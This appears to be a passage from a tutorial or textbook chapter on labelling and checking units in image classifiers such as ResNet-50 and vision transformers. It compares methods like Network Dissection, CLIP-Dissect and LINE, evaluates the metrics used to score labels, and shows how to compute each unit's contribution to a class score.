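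Weak activations can add up to a large contribution because the class weight multiplies them too. Suppose a unit has an activation of 4 on each of 100 images of snow and 0.5 on each of 10,000 other images. With a class weight of 1, it adds a total of 400 points to the scores of the snow images and 5,000 to the others. The label "snow" describes about 7% of what the unit adds over the whole dataset.

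For a single picture of snow, the label may still be a good explanation, because it fits the image and the unit adds 4 there. The label is most likely to mislead when someone uses it for an image where the activation is only 0.5. Anyone explaining a single decision should therefore check whether the activation falls in the range used to determine the label.

### Weighted sums of concepts

Oikarinen and Weng propose describing the full range of activations with a weighted sum, which they call a linear explanation. It predicts the activation of unit $k$ on image $x$ as

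$$\hat a_k(x) = \sum_i v_{k,i}\, P(i \mid x)$$

where $P(i \mid x)$ is the probability that concept $i$ is present in the image and $v_{k,i}$ is that concept's weight in the description. The probabilities can come from human labels or from SigLIP, a model similar to CLIP.

The fitting starts with a regression that finds weights to predict the activations while keeping most weights at zero. A search then builds a short list by repeatedly adding whichever of the ten most promising concepts improves the prediction most. It stops after ten concepts, or earlier if another would improve the prediction too little. The procedure takes about four seconds per unit.

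Unit 136 in the last stage of ResNet-50 shows why the full range of activations matters. Its description begins "2.78 × snowmobile + 2.60 × ski + 1.97 × sled", and its strongest activations come from snow and skiing. At lower activations, however, it also responds to dog-like animals, which methods that use only the images that activate a unit most missed.

A weighted sum also works well with a linear classifier, because the class weight can multiply each term separately:

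$$w_{c,k}\,\hat a_k(x) = \sum_i w_{c,k}\,v_{k,i}\,P(i \mid x)$$

If unit 136 had a class weight of 0.2 for some class, a picture that certainly contained a ski would get 0.2 × 2.60 = 0.52 points from the "ski" term. A logical formula can't divide a contribution this way, because it only separates pixels that satisfy it from pixels that don't.

The division is only as good as the prediction, though. In the last stage of ResNet-50, the average correlation between predicted and actual activations was 0.38 with SigLIP's probabilities, compared with 0.12 with Network Dissection's labels. But a correlation of 0.38 accounts for only about 14% of the variation. When the researchers ran the network with the predicted activations in place of the real ones, the weighted sums scored 0.07 on a scale where 0 is no better than always using the unit's mean activation and 1 is a perfect substitute. The weighted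 sums are the more complete descriptions, but they leave most of a typical unit's behaviour unexplained.

### Labels from an open vocabulary

A description can't include a concept that is missing from the vocabulary. For logical formulas, La Rosa and Gilpin reduce this problem with the segmentation model described earlier, which accepts any list of words. Users can inspect the first formulas, add or remove words, and run the search again.

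*CLIP-Dissect* (Oikarinen and Weng, 2022) needs no outlines, only unlabelled images and a list of words. CLIP picks the word from this list that best fits the images on which a unit's average activation is highest. Dorszewski and colleagues used this method to label units in vision transformers.

To make the choice, the researchers compare each word $t$ with the set $B_k$ of images that most activate unit $k$, using the score

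$$\log p(t \mid B_k) - \lambda \log p(t)$$

The first term is high if the word fits all the images in the set, according to CLIP. The second, weighted by $\lambda$, lowers the score of words that also fit the top images of other units. Because nobody knows how many images belong in $B_k$, the best version gives each image a probability of membership, which falls from 0.998 for the top image to 0.97 for the 100th and is zero for the rest.

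The researchers tested the method on the output units of ResNet-50, where the correct label is the name of the class. It chose the right name out of 1,000 for 95% of them. When they instead used cosine similarity, a standard measure of how well two lists of numbers match, to compare activations and CLIP scores over all images, accuracy was only 16%. They suspect this measure gives too much weight to images that barely activate the unit.

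This test favours a method that ignores weak activations, since an output unit should be most active on its own class. Units in the previous layer may not be most active on any one class, and their top 100 images account for only about 2% of their effect. The researchers found that the labels for 500 randomly chosen units were a good match 65.5% of the time.

CLIP-Dissect describes five layers of ResNet-50 in less than four minutes, while Network Dissection takes over four hours. It can also find concepts that are absent from the probe dataset. With a probe dataset that had no pictures of dogs, it gave the correct breed for 46 of 118 output units that detected dog breeds. However, it ignores where in the image a unit is active, and it is unlikely to work well on subjects CLIP has learned little about, such as astronomical images.

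In ResNet-50, units with a larger weight for a class tended to have labels closer in meaning to the class name. This tendency was weak across all two million weights, with a correlation of 0.12, and stronger among the largest 50,000, at 0.26. Some of the units with the highest weights had labels that nearly repeated the class name. Such labels make poor explanations. If an image is classified as a heron because of the heron unit, we still don't know what the unit recognises about herons.

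*LINE* removes the fixed word list by using a language model to propose new descriptions:

1. Start with ten ImageNet class names: the five that activate the unit most and five chosen at random.
2. Give the language model the current descriptions and their scores, and ask for a new one.
3. Generate five pictures of the new description with an image generator.
4. Run the classifier on the pictures and use the unit's mean activation as the score.
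5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 ten times, then ask for a summary of the three best descriptions and score that too.

The highest-scoring description becomes the label. For one ResNet-50 unit, the best starting name was "pool table", with a score of 0.88, followed by "dumbbell" and "barbell". The third proposal, "weightlifting", scored 1.46 and became the label. The final summary, "table-based exercise", scored 0.66.

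LINE's labels had an average AUC of 0.95 on 100 units from each of six networks, compared with 0.84 for CLIP-Dissect. About a quarter of LINE's final labels were new descriptions from the language model. The test used pictures from the same image generator as the method, which could have raised LINE's score, but LINE still reached 0.93 with a different generator.

On real photographs, the correlation between a unit's activation and how well its label fitted each image was 0.047. That was the highest of the four methods compared, but it is close to zero, so the labels barely predict how active a unit will be on an ordinary photograph. For a ResNet-18 trained on ImageNet, joining the three best descriptions with "and" raised the correlation from 0.057 to 0.097, which suggests that a single description omits part of what these units respond to.

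LINE tends to pursue whichever theme already scores highest, so it can miss the other themes of a polysemantic unit. "Weightlifting" is a better label than "pool table" for the unit above, but it doesn't explain why pool tables activate the unit.

### Concepts spread over many units

These methods all look for a description of a given unit. In *Net2Vec*, Fong and Vedaldi (2018) instead start with a concept and look for the units that encode it. They point out that a layer usually has far fewer units than complex scenes have concepts, so at least some concepts must involve combinations of units.

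For each concept, they learned one weight per unit and used the weighted sum of thresholded activation maps to predict which pixels belonged to the concept. They also trained classifiers on the units' average activations to predict whether the concept appeared anywhere in the image. They compared both methods with the best single unit on images not used in training.

In the last convolutional layer of AlexNet, the combination outlined 76% of concepts at least as well as the best unit did, and detected the presence of 88% at least as well. The exceptions were mostly very small objects or concepts with few training examples, whose weights were hard to learn. In networks trained with class labels, combinations outlined concepts two to four times as well as single units on average.

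The number of units required depended on the concept. Performance at outlining concepts peaked with about eight of the layer's 256 units for parts and materials, 16 for objects and 128 for colours. Units also served more than one concept. Unit 66 seemed to detect the torsos of farm animals and helped to identify sheep, horses and cows.

Single-unit labels still carry some information about these combinations. For 82% of the concepts, units with a higher IoU tended to have a larger weight in the combination. But a label on one unit can't show that the concept depends on the whole group. Suppose 16 units together encode "dog", each adds 0.2 to the score for "terrier", and each has a different label, such as "fur", "ear" or "grass". Together they add 3.2 to the score, but the list of contributions has 16 small entries, none labeled "dog".

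## Check whether the labels are right

Different methods can give the same unit different names. For one ResNet-50 unit, *LINE* began with "pool table" and ended with "weightlifting". To choose between such labels, we need a score for how well each one describes the unit. Researchers have used many scores, often without explaining their choice. Oikarinen and colleagues showed that the scores used in 19 studies all fit one framework.

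### Scoring a label

The framework compares two lists, each with one entry per image (or per pixel, for Network Dissection). The first contains the unit's activations, and the second contains the probability that the labelled concept is present, according to human annotations, raters or a model such as SigLIP. A metric turns the two lists into a single number.

The framework treats the label as a prediction of when the unit will be active. Recall is then the share of active images that contain the concept, and precision is the share of images with the concept that activate the unit. (Some papers treat the unit as the predictor, which swaps the two names.)

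Oikarinen and colleagues show how these metrics can mislead by imagining a unit that is active only on pets. The probe dataset has six images: two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo.

| Label | Recall | Precision | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 0.67 | 1 | 0.67 |
| Cat | 0.33 | 1 | 0.33 |
| Pet | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Animal | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

"Animal" has perfect recall because every active image shows an animal, but half the animals don't activate the unit. "Dog" and "cat" have perfect precision because every dog and cat activates the unit, but each label misses some of the active images. A label can therefore have perfect recall when it is too general, or perfect precision when it is too narrow, and only IoU identifies "pet" as the best label.

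The most common human check measures only recall. Raters see the images that activate a unit most and judge whether the label describes them, but they never see images that contain the concept and don't activate the unit. Bau and colleagues used this kind of check on AlexNet, so their raters could not tell when a label was too general.

### Which metrics pass

Oikarinen and colleagues turned these two kinds of error into tests. The missing-labels test removes a random half of a concept's labels, which simulates a label that is too narrow. The extra-labels test adds as many false labels as there are true ones, which simulates a label that is too general. If the original label was right, its score should fall in both tests.

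They tried 18 metrics on simulated units that matched a concept perfectly and on real units from vision and language models. To pass, a metric's score had to fall in more than 90% of cases in every test. Only five metrics passed:

- Pearson correlation, which measures how closely the two lists rise and fall together
- cosine similarity
- AUPRC, the area under a curve that plots precision against recall
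- IoU
- F1, which combines precision and recall into one number

The table shows the share of real units whose score fell, for these five and for four that failed. "AUC" is the version defined earlier, which Oikarinen and colleagues call inverse AUC.

| Metric | Missing labels | Extra labels | Passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation | 99.4% | 99.9% | Yes |
| Cosine similarity | 99.5% | 99.3% | Yes |
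| AUPRC | 95.6% | 99.5% | Yes |
| IoU | 93.6% | 99.8% | Yes |
| F1 | 93.7% | 99.8% | Yes |
| Recall | 98.7% | 0% | No |
| Precision | 45.7% | 99.8% | No |
| AUC | 52.8% | 100.0% | No |
| Accuracy | 23.8% | 70.4% | No |

Most failures come from rare concepts. If a unit is active on exactly 10 of 10,000 images, and those 10 are the only ones that show a heron, the label "heron" is perfect. It can be compared with two worse labels, one that covers only five of the heron images and one that covers all 10 plus 10 images of other birds.

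| Label | Accuracy | AUC | IoU | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 10 herons | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Five of the herons | 0.9995 | 0.9997 | 0.5 | 0.71 |
| The herons and 10 other birds | 0.999 | 0.75 | 0.5 | 0.71 |

Accuracy hardly changes because it mostly counts the thousands of images that neither contain the concept nor activate the unit. AUC penalises the label that is too general but not the one that is too narrow. This may partly explain why LINE's labels had a high AUC on generated pictures but a correlation close to zero on real photographs.

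Another problem is that tests with generated pictures usually count a picture as showing a concept only if the generator made it for that concept, so they count an ordinary photograph of a heron as having no heron in it.

A metric can pass both tests and still be poor, so Oikarinen and colleagues also compared the metrics on units whose correct label they knew, mostly output units. They measured how consistently each metric scored correct labels above incorrect ones, on a scale where 1 is perfect. Correlation did best at 0.88, followed by cosine similarity at 0.87, AUPRC at 0.84, and IoU and F1 at 0.81. Recall reached 0.67. IoU and F1 tie because they always rank labels in the same order:

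$$\mathrm{F1} = \frac{2\,\mathrm{IoU}}{1+\mathrm{IoU}}$$

Correlation probably does better than IoU because it uses the full range of activations, whereas IoU only distinguishes active from inactive. It is also safer than cosine similarity, which changes if a constant is added to every activation. However, output units may not be typical. *Select, Hypothesize and Verify* (2026) points out that success on them doesn't show whether labels are accurate in the previous layer, whose class weights we want to read.

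### Asking people about all the images

Correlation is expensive to measure with human raters because they must judge every image, not just those that activate the unit most. Having three raters judge each of the 50,000 images in the ImageNet validation set would cost about $600 for one label. Errors are also a serious problem when concepts are rare, and the raters were wrong about 13% of the time. If 50 of the 50,000 images contained a concept, a single rater with that error rate would correctly mark about 44 of them and wrongly mark about 6,500 others.

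Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations*, found a cheaper way to check labels with human raters. They mostly showed raters images that strongly activated the unit and that SigLIP rated as likely to contain the concept, then weighted the answers to correct for this uneven selection. They also combined the answers with SigLIP's estimates to reduce the effect of any one rater's mistake. With 90 images and two raters per image, each label cost $0.72 to check, and the expected error in its correlation was 12% to 16%.

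They used this approach to compare five labelling methods on 100 random units each from ResNet-50 and the vision transformer ViT-B/16. The linear explanation described earlier, limited to one concept, did best, with an average correlation of 0.19. CLIP-Dissect reached 0.16, and the other three about 0.12. Two of those three used large language models, and the researchers suggest that these two methods produced descriptions that were too specific because they relied only on the strongest activations.

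A correlation of 0.19 accounts for about 4% of the variation in a unit's activation. Rater errors lower this figure, and a label that only marks whether a concept is present can't predict every activation exactly. Even so, a typical one-word label is little help in predicting how active the unit will be on an ordinary image.

### The same units with two probe datasets

A metric can only test a label on the images it is given. In *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022) examined how much the choice of images matters by running Network Dissection twice on a ResNet-18 trained to classify scenes. They used 19,733 images from ADE20k for the first run and 10,103 from Pascal for the second. Both image collections are part of Broden.

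With both datasets, 123 units passed the IoU cutoff of 0.04. Of these, 60 received very different labels. (The paper's appendix, which lists every unit, puts the number at 69.) Here are five of the 123, with their IoU scores:

| Unit | Label from ADE20k | Label from Pascal |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | Plant (0.08) | Potted plant (0.19) |
| 435 | Runway (0.07) | Airplane (0.19) |
| 239 | Pool table (0.07) | Horse (0.17) |
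| 257 | Tent (0.04) | Bus (0.28) |
| 446 | Pool table (0.19) | TV (0.09) |

The labels for the first two units are at least related, but those for the other units have little in common. If unit 239 raised the score for a recreation room, this would look sensible with the label "pool table" but like a mistake with the label "horse".

The Pascal and ADE20k datasets differ in content. Dogs appear in 12% of Pascal images but only 0.5% of ADE20k images. Pascal's bedroom pictures tend to show a person or animal asleep on a bed, while ADE20k's show the whole room.

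Another possible explanation is that the units are polysemantic and each dataset reveals a different part of what they respond to. Ramaswamy and colleagues reject this because only 7 of the 69 units scored above 0.04 for both of their labels. But a low score is weak evidence if the concept is rare. A unit's mask covers 0.5% of the pixels, so if horses cover a smaller share $f$, the IoU for "horse" cannot exceed $f/0.005$. Where horses cover less than 0.02% of the pixels, even a perfect horse detector would score below 0.04. Some of these units may therefore respond to both concepts.

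For the same reason, the label with the higher score isn't necessarily the better one. "Bus" may score higher than "tent" partly because buses cover more of Pascal than tents do of ADE20k. A fairer comparison would test both labels on a set of images with plenty of buses and tents.

Ramaswamy and colleagues recommend using a probe dataset that resembles the training images. To measure this, they retrained the network's last layer on each probe dataset to reproduce the original network's predictions. The new layer's predictions matched the original's 75.7% of the time for ADE20k and 63.7% for Pascal. ADE20k's labels are therefore somewhat more trustworthy for this classifier, but neither dataset is a close substitute for the training images.

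### Concepts that are harder to learn than classes

Ramaswamy and colleagues found that concepts are often harder to recognise than the classes they are used to explain. We might expect the reverse: if a network recognises a bathroom by its bathtub, bathtubs should be easier to recognise than bathrooms. They trained linear classifiers to detect Broden concepts from the features of a ResNet-18, then compared the average precision of these detectors with that of the scene classifier on its own classes. Average precision is high when images with the concept or class rank above those without it. They adjusted the scores as if every concept and class were equally common.

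The median score was 7.6% for concepts and 37.5% for scene classes. For a collection of bird photographs, it was 2.3% for concepts and 65.9% for species. Concepts also scored lower than classes when the comparison used the concepts that mattered most in explanations from a related method. For example, "bathroom" scored 43.3%, compared with 39.9% for "toilet", 18.8% for "shower" and 11.1% for "bathtub". Each of the ten scene classes examined had at least one concept among its top five that was harder to learn than the class itself.

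Ramaswamy and colleagues conclude that explanations should use only concepts that are easier to learn than the classes. This seems too strict, because their comparison favours the classes. A whole network was trained to recognise scenes, while the concept detectors were linear classifiers on features learned for another task, sometimes trained with little more than ten examples of the concept. The features probably weren't the main problem, since features from a scene network gave similar results, but the shortage of examples could still have made the concepts seem harder to learn.

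A class can also be easier to recognise than any of the concepts that support it, so a network could recognise bathrooms well using fixture detectors that are individually poor. Suppose five detectors each respond to a different bathroom fixture, and each is active in 40% of bathrooms and 5% of other rooms, independently of the others. A single detector is eight times as likely to be active in a bathroom as in another room. At least two of the five are about 29 times as likely to be active in a bathroom, because this happens in 66% of bathrooms but only 2.3% of other rooms.

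Low learnability is a better argument against the label on a single unit. A linear classifier can use any combination of units, including one unit alone, so if it can't detect screen doors using all the units in a layer, the label "screen door" on any one of those units is doubtful. But a classifier trained on only a few examples can do worse than the best single unit, as Fong and Vedaldi found for some rare concepts. In that case, the unit's own score on new images is better evidence.

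### Changing labels by changing the images

Labels can also change when the probe images still look the same to a person. In *Corrupting Neuron Explanations of Deep Visual Features*, Srivastava, Oikarinen and Weng (2023) added random noise to the probe images and relabelled the units in the last convolutional layer of a VGG-16 scene classifier. They used Network Dissection and MILAN, which writes a short description of the images that activate a unit most.

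| Standard deviation of the noise (pixel values run from 0 to 1) | Network Dissection labels changed | MILAN descriptions changed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1% | 18% |
| 0.02 | 6% | 29% |
| 0.05 | 18% | 42% |

The noise was hard to see even at the highest level. Labels in earlier layers changed less often.

Deliberate changes were far more effective. For each image, the researchers calculated a small alteration that lowered the unit's activation where its current concept appeared and raised it where another concept appeared. They altered fewer than 10% of the probe images, and no pixel value by more than 4/255. This changed 96% of the labels they targeted in the last convolutional layer of VGG-16 and 99% in the last stage of ResNet-50. When they tried to produce a particular new label, they succeeded 49% and 23% of the time, respectively.

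In one attack, altering 2,532 of Broden's 63,296 images changed the label of unit 191 in VGG-16 from "bus" to "bed". The IoU for "bed" was 0.17, which would normally count as a good match. In a similar attack on MILAN, the network's accuracy on the probe images fell by less than two percentage points, so checking accuracy would probably not reveal the tampering.

The attack changes how the unit responds to the altered images, so "bed" accurately describes its behaviour there. The attack doesn't show that the original label was wrong. It is most dangerous when a company under audit supplies the probe images itself. The results for random noise matter more for ordinary use, because they suggest that many units have two or more labels that fit almost equally well.

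Yan, Oikarinen and Weng (2025), in *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability*, find these near-ties by labeling the unit again on 100 new probe datasets, each drawn at random from the original images with repeats allowed. They then report the smallest set of labels that covers at least 95 of the 100 results. For CLIP-Dissect, this took about 30% more time than a single run, because the activations don't have to be recalculated.

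| Network | Network Dissection: rounds with the most common label | CLIP-Dissect: rounds with the most common label |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 79% | 67% |
| ViT-B/16 | 91% | 51% |
| ConvNeXt-Base | 28% | 54% |

For ConvNeXt-Base, a newer convolutional network, Network Dissection needed an average of seven labels per unit to cover 90% of the rounds, compared with two for ResNet-50. A single label for a ConvNeXt unit would therefore depend largely on which images happened to be in the probe dataset.

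A stable label can still be wrong. Network Dissection was most stable on ViT-B/16, but in an automated comparison by Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues, its labels for other units of that network had an average correlation of only 0.03 with the units' activations, though the method wasn't designed for those units, which have no activation map. Yan and colleagues also give a mathematical guarantee that the set contains the right label, but it assumes that the right label is in the vocabulary and scores clearly higher than every other label. Both assumptions are in doubt for many units.

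Their analysis also gives a cautious estimate of how many images a reliable score requires. If $n$ is the number of images in which the unit is active or the concept is present, then with probability $1-\delta$ every IoU is within

$$r = \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2|C|/\delta)}{2n}}$$

of its true value, where $|C|$ is the number of candidate concepts. With 1,197 concepts and 95% confidence, a margin of 0.05 requires about 2,200 such images for each concept. That margin is already larger than Network Dissection's cutoff of 0.04. Actual errors are usually smaller than this limit, but a score of 0.05 based on a few dozen images is clearly not reliable.

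### A checking routine

These results suggest four checks before using a label to explain a decision:

1. **Test the label on new images.** The winning label owes part of its score to luck, so evaluate it on images that played no part in choosing it. *Contrastive Semantic Projection* (2026), for example, reports all its results on held-out test images.
2. **Try a second probe dataset.** At least one of the two should resemble the training images. If the labels disagree, score both on images that contain enough examples of each concept. Resampling the images is a useful extra check, but it can't replace a different dataset.
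3. **Use a metric that passes both tests.** Correlation is a good default because it takes weak activations into account. The images must include some that show the concept but don't activate the unit.
4. **Allow "unlabelled" as an answer.** Dorszewski and colleagues did this for neurons whose best match scored too low. There is no agreed cutoff, so an explanation should state the one it uses. Unlabelled units still have class weights, so the explanation should list their contributions too.

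## Compute how much each unit adds to a class score

A label describes what a unit responds to, but the unit only helps to explain a decision if the class score depends on it. When a linear classifier reads the units directly, each unit's share of the score is a single product, its contribution:

$$\text{contribution of unit } k \text{ to class } c = w_{c,k}\,a_k$$

The class score is the constant $b_c$ plus the contributions of all the units. *Measuring and improving the quality of visual explanations* (2020) defines the attribution of a unit in the layer before the classifier in the same way.

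### A worked example

Suppose a small invented network has four units, three of them with labels. Here is how it scores one picture for the class "bedroom":

| | Activation | Class weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Bed" unit | 2.0 | 1.2 | 2.4 |
| "Lamp" unit | 1.0 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| "Stove" unit | 0.5 | −0.8 | −0.4 |
| Unlabelled unit | 1.5 | 0.3 | 0.45 |
| Constant | | | 0.1 |
| Class score | | | 2.95 |

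The bed unit adds most of the score, and the stove unit lowers it slightly. Together, the labelled units add 2.4 + 0.4 − 0.4 = 2.4 points, or 81% of the score.

That percentage can be misleading because positive and negative contributions cancel. If the network had two more unlabelled units, one adding 3 points and the other subtracting 3, the score would still be 2.95 and the labelled units would still add up to 81% of it, even though the two largest contributions would have no label. Comparing absolute values is safer. By that measure, the labelled units account for 3.2 of 3.65 points (88%) in the original network, but only 3.2 of 9.65 (33%) in the larger one.

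Coverage is a bigger concern in a real network, where a short list leaves out most of the units. In ResNet-50, a thousand unlabelled units that each add 0.005 would together add 5 points, twice as much as the bed unit adds in the example.

Setting a unit's pooled activation to zero subtracts exactly that unit's contribution from the class score. Removing the bed unit lowers the score from 2.95 to 0.55, while removing the stove unit raises it to 3.35. The effects add up, so removing both the bed and lamp units leaves a score of 0.15. They add up because the classifier only sums the units' contributions, and zeroing one pooled activation doesn't change the others.

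This calculation is exact for a class score, but not for the network's final answer, which also depends on the other classes' scores. If "hotel room" also had a weight of 1.2 for the bed unit, removing that unit would lower both scores by 2.4 and leave the gap between them unchanged.

### How researchers first explained single predictions this way

The 2017 action classifier described earlier used features from ResNet-152, a deeper version of ResNet-50. Zhou and colleagues ranked the units by how much each contributed to the predicted action, then enlarged the top units' activation maps to the size of the image and marked the area where each unit was most active. This produced a list of concepts with a heatmap for each. In the gardening picture misclassified as "cutting vegetables", the second-ranked unit was a table detector that had responded to the ground.

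The published cases illustrate the method but don't test it. Zhou and colleagues didn't measure how often the top units made sense, or remove any units to see whether the prediction changed. The "table" unit is a plausible cause of the error, but its rank alone doesn't show that it was decisive. It would be decisive only if its effect on the gap between the "cutting vegetables" and "gardening" scores were larger than the gap itself.

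Even a weakly active unit gets a marked area, because the researchers set the threshold for each area from the unit's activations in that one image. The unit's label comes from the strongest 0.5% of its activations over a whole dataset. So if a table unit's marked area is on the ground, the unit may have been less active there than it usually is on tables.

### From contributions to sentences

A unit's contribution can also be combined with a description richer than a single label. Guo, Anderson and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Network Interpretation via Fine-Grained Textual Summarization*, did this for a bird species classifier. They used captions of bird photographs to estimate how likely each attribute, such as "red eye", was to describe what a unit responds to. For a given picture, they multiplied these probabilities by the unit's normalised contribution and added the results over all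 units. They then used the top five attributes to fill in a sentence explaining the classification. The explanation for one picture was that the bird was an eared grebe because of its black crown, long neck, black head, red eye and white throat.

Adding points across units helps when a unit responds to more than one attribute. Suppose one unit responds equally to blue heads and black heads and contributes 2 points, split evenly between them, while another responds only to blue heads and contributes 1. "Blue head" gets 1 + 1 = 2 points and "black head" gets 1. If the second unit is inactive, the two attributes tie, and the points don't show which one is in the picture.

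Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *TextCAM*, replaced the attribute probabilities with directions in CLIP's embedding space, where similar images and texts lie close together. For each unit, they found the direction that best separates the images with the highest activations from those with the lowest. They multiplied each direction by the unit's contribution, added the results, and searched for a few phrases whose embeddings came close to the sum.

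In one demonstration of how much the class weights matter, they trained two linear classifiers on the same fixed network, one to recognise shapes and the other colours. For a picture of a blue cube, the two heatmaps were nearly identical, but the explanations were "cube" for the first and "blue" for the second. The activations were the same, so the difference must have come from the weights.

Both methods produce more natural descriptions, but their phrases don't have exact shares of the class score, unlike the points in the bedroom table, which add up to it.

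### One image or a whole class

The bedroom table covers only one picture. To find which units support "bedroom" in general, we can average each unit's activation over many bedroom pictures and multiply that average by the unit's weight for the bedroom class. These mean contributions, plus the constant, add up to the average bedroom score for those pictures.

The class weight alone can give a very different impression, as another invented example shows:

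| Unit | Class weight | Mean activation, bedrooms | Mean activation, all images | Mean contribution, bedrooms | Excess over all images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Bed" | 1.2 | 1.6 | 0.2 | 1.92 | 1.68 |
| "Canopy" | 2.5 | 0.1 | 0.02 | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| "Wall" | 0.3 | 4.0 | 3.8 | 1.20 | 0.06 |

The canopy unit has the largest weight but adds little to the bedroom score of a typical bedroom picture, because few bedrooms have a canopy. In a picture with a canopy, the unit could have an activation of 2 and add 5 points. Mean contributions show which units usually support "bedroom", but explaining a particular picture requires the contributions on that picture.

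The last column corrects for units that are active almost everywhere. The wall unit adds 1.2 points to the "bedroom" score of the average bedroom, but it adds nearly as much to that of any other picture, so it does little to distinguish bedrooms from other scenes. For a single image, the same correction subtracts the unit's average activation from its activation on that image before multiplying by the weight.

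Guo and colleagues used weight times activation for single images but only the weight for whole classes. Zhou and colleagues also ranked the units for each class by weight alone in their 2015 work on pooled networks. This ranking shows which units would add most to the class score if each activation rose by one, but some activations may never rise nearly that much.

### Why raw weights depend on scale

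If we multiply a unit's activations by ten and divide all its class weights by ten, every contribution and class score stays the same, but the unit falls in a ranking by weight. The size of a weight therefore depends partly on the scale of the activations.

UNF Pressbooks' *Explain Individual Predictions* gives an example using a linear model that predicts bicycle rentals. On one winter day, being a working day adds 124.9 rentals and a temperature of 1.6 °C adds 177.6. The temperature weight is therefore about 111 rentals per degree, smaller than the weight for a working day, but at 20 °C the temperature would add more than 2,200 rentals.

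The same problem can arise from how a program pools the activation maps. Summing a 7 by 7 map gives a number 49 times as large as averaging it, so the weights must be 1/49 as large to produce the same scores. Combining weights from one version with activations from the other makes every contribution wrong by a factor of 49.

Two common methods make weights comparable. The first is to standardise each unit's activations to a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one before fitting the classifier, which UNF Pressbooks' *visual interpretation* suggests for linear models in general. The second is to multiply each fitted weight by the standard deviation of the unit's activations. The second method is better for explaining an existing classifier because it leaves the classifier unchanged. Standardising first can produce a different classifier if the training penalises large weights, since units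 with small activations need larger weights to have the same effect.

Raw weights are easier to compare when all the units share a scale. *A Composite Activation Function for Learning Stable Binary Representations* (2026) makes every unit feeding the classifier either 0 or 1 and measures each unit's importance by the size of its weight. An active unit therefore adds exactly its weight to the class score, but the weight doesn't show how often the unit is active.

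### When other layers come in between

The contribution formula doesn't apply to the convolutional units of the original AlexNet and VGG networks, because fully connected layers separate those units from the class scores.

One solution is to fit a new linear classifier to the pooled activations. Such a classifier can be reasonably accurate. In the 2015 work, one fitted to features from a modified GoogLeNet, another convolutional network, reached 70.6% accuracy on a dataset of 40 human actions. However, the unit contributions computed from the new classifier explain the original network's decisions only to the extent that both classifiers use the units in the same way.

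The alternative is to measure how much each unit matters in the original network. *Grad-CAM* (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016) uses the gradient, the rate at which the class score changes when an activation rises slightly, and averages it over all positions in a unit's map to get one weight per unit. In a network with average pooling and a linear classifier, this weight equals the class weight up to a constant factor shared by all units. In other networks, the weight can differ from image to image, and it describes only small changes around the current activations.

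A small example shows why no single number can replace the contribution in such networks. Suppose two units feed a layer that outputs $\max(0, a_1 + a_2 - 3)$, and this output is the class score. If both activations are 2, the score is 1. Three reasonable measures of importance give three different answers:

| Measure | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient times activation | 2 | 2 | 4 |
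| Drop in score when only this unit is set to zero | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |

The first measure gives a total of 4 because it ignores the constant of −3. *Measuring and improving the quality of visual explanations* shows that including the constants from all the later layers makes the sum exact again for networks with ReLU (here, 2 + 2 − 3 = 1). But the weights in that sum apply only while the same later units remain active. The second measure counts the same point twice because removing either unit reduces the score to zero.

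Integrated gradients averages the gradient as all the activations rise together from zero to their actual values. Here the gradient is 0 for the first three-quarters of the way and 1 for the rest, so its average is 0.25, and each unit gets 0.25 × 2 = 0.5. The units' contributions always add up to the change in the score between the starting point and the actual activations.

*Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition* (2026) applies this measure to the inner layers of ResNet-50. For each of the 50,000 images in the ImageNet validation set, it adds the results over all positions in a unit's map to get one value per unit. This extends contributions to layers that have no class weights, but a unit's contribution there depends on the choice of measure and starting point, whereas at the last layer it is one term of the sum that the network calculates.

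### Connecting every layer to the classifier

*NeuroView* (Barberan, Balestriero and Baraniuk, 2021) changes the network so that units in every layer have class weights. It reduces each unit's map to one number between 0 and 1, feeds the numbers from all layers into a single linear classifier, and then trains the whole network from scratch.

On ten kinds of scene, the design was usually about as accurate as the ordinary network. With VGG11 it reached 94.0%, compared with 92.9% for the ordinary version, and with ResNet-50 it reached 91.9%, compared with 92.7%. AlexNet's accuracy rose from 79.6% to 89.6%. Choosing among ten classes is easy, so these results don't show that the design would do as well on ImageNet's 1,000 classes.

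The researchers labelled the units with Network Dissection and added up the class weights of all units with the same label. For "ballroom", a chequered texture had the highest total and sky the lowest. For "barn", sky had the highest and a grid texture the lowest. These totals depend on how many units share a label. They are also totals of weights, not contributions, so they don't show how active the units are in pictures of barns.

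NeuroView's contributions still add up to the class score, but setting a unit to zero inside the network no longer changes the score by only that unit's contribution. A unit in an early layer also affects later layers, which have their own connections to the classifier, while the unit's class weight reflects only its direct connection.

### Transformers

A standard vision transformer also ends in a linear classifier. *Analyzing Vision Transformers for Image Classification in Class Embedding Space* (Vilas, Schaumlöffel and Roig, 2023) describes how the network processes a list of numbers, called a token, for each image patch, along with an extra "class token" that collects information for the decision. The classifier multiplies the final class token by one set of weights per class. Some versions use the average of the patch tokens instead. In both cases, the contribution formula applies to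 the numbers that enter the classifier.

Those numbers can be negative, so a negative weight can raise the score. For example, a value of −2 with a class weight of −0.5 contributes +1. It is also less clear what to label, because the values in the final token are not the neurons researchers usually study in transformers.

Those neurons are in the network's MLP layers, where each neuron adds a multiple of a fixed list of numbers, $u_n$, to a token. Multiplying that list by the class weights $w_c$ gives the neuron an effective class weight:

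$$w_{c,n} = w_c \cdot u_n$$

The neuron's direct contribution is this weight times its activation. In most vision transformers this product needs a correction, because a normalisation step rescales the final token by a different factor for each image. Neurons in earlier blocks also influence the score indirectly, by changing what later blocks compute.

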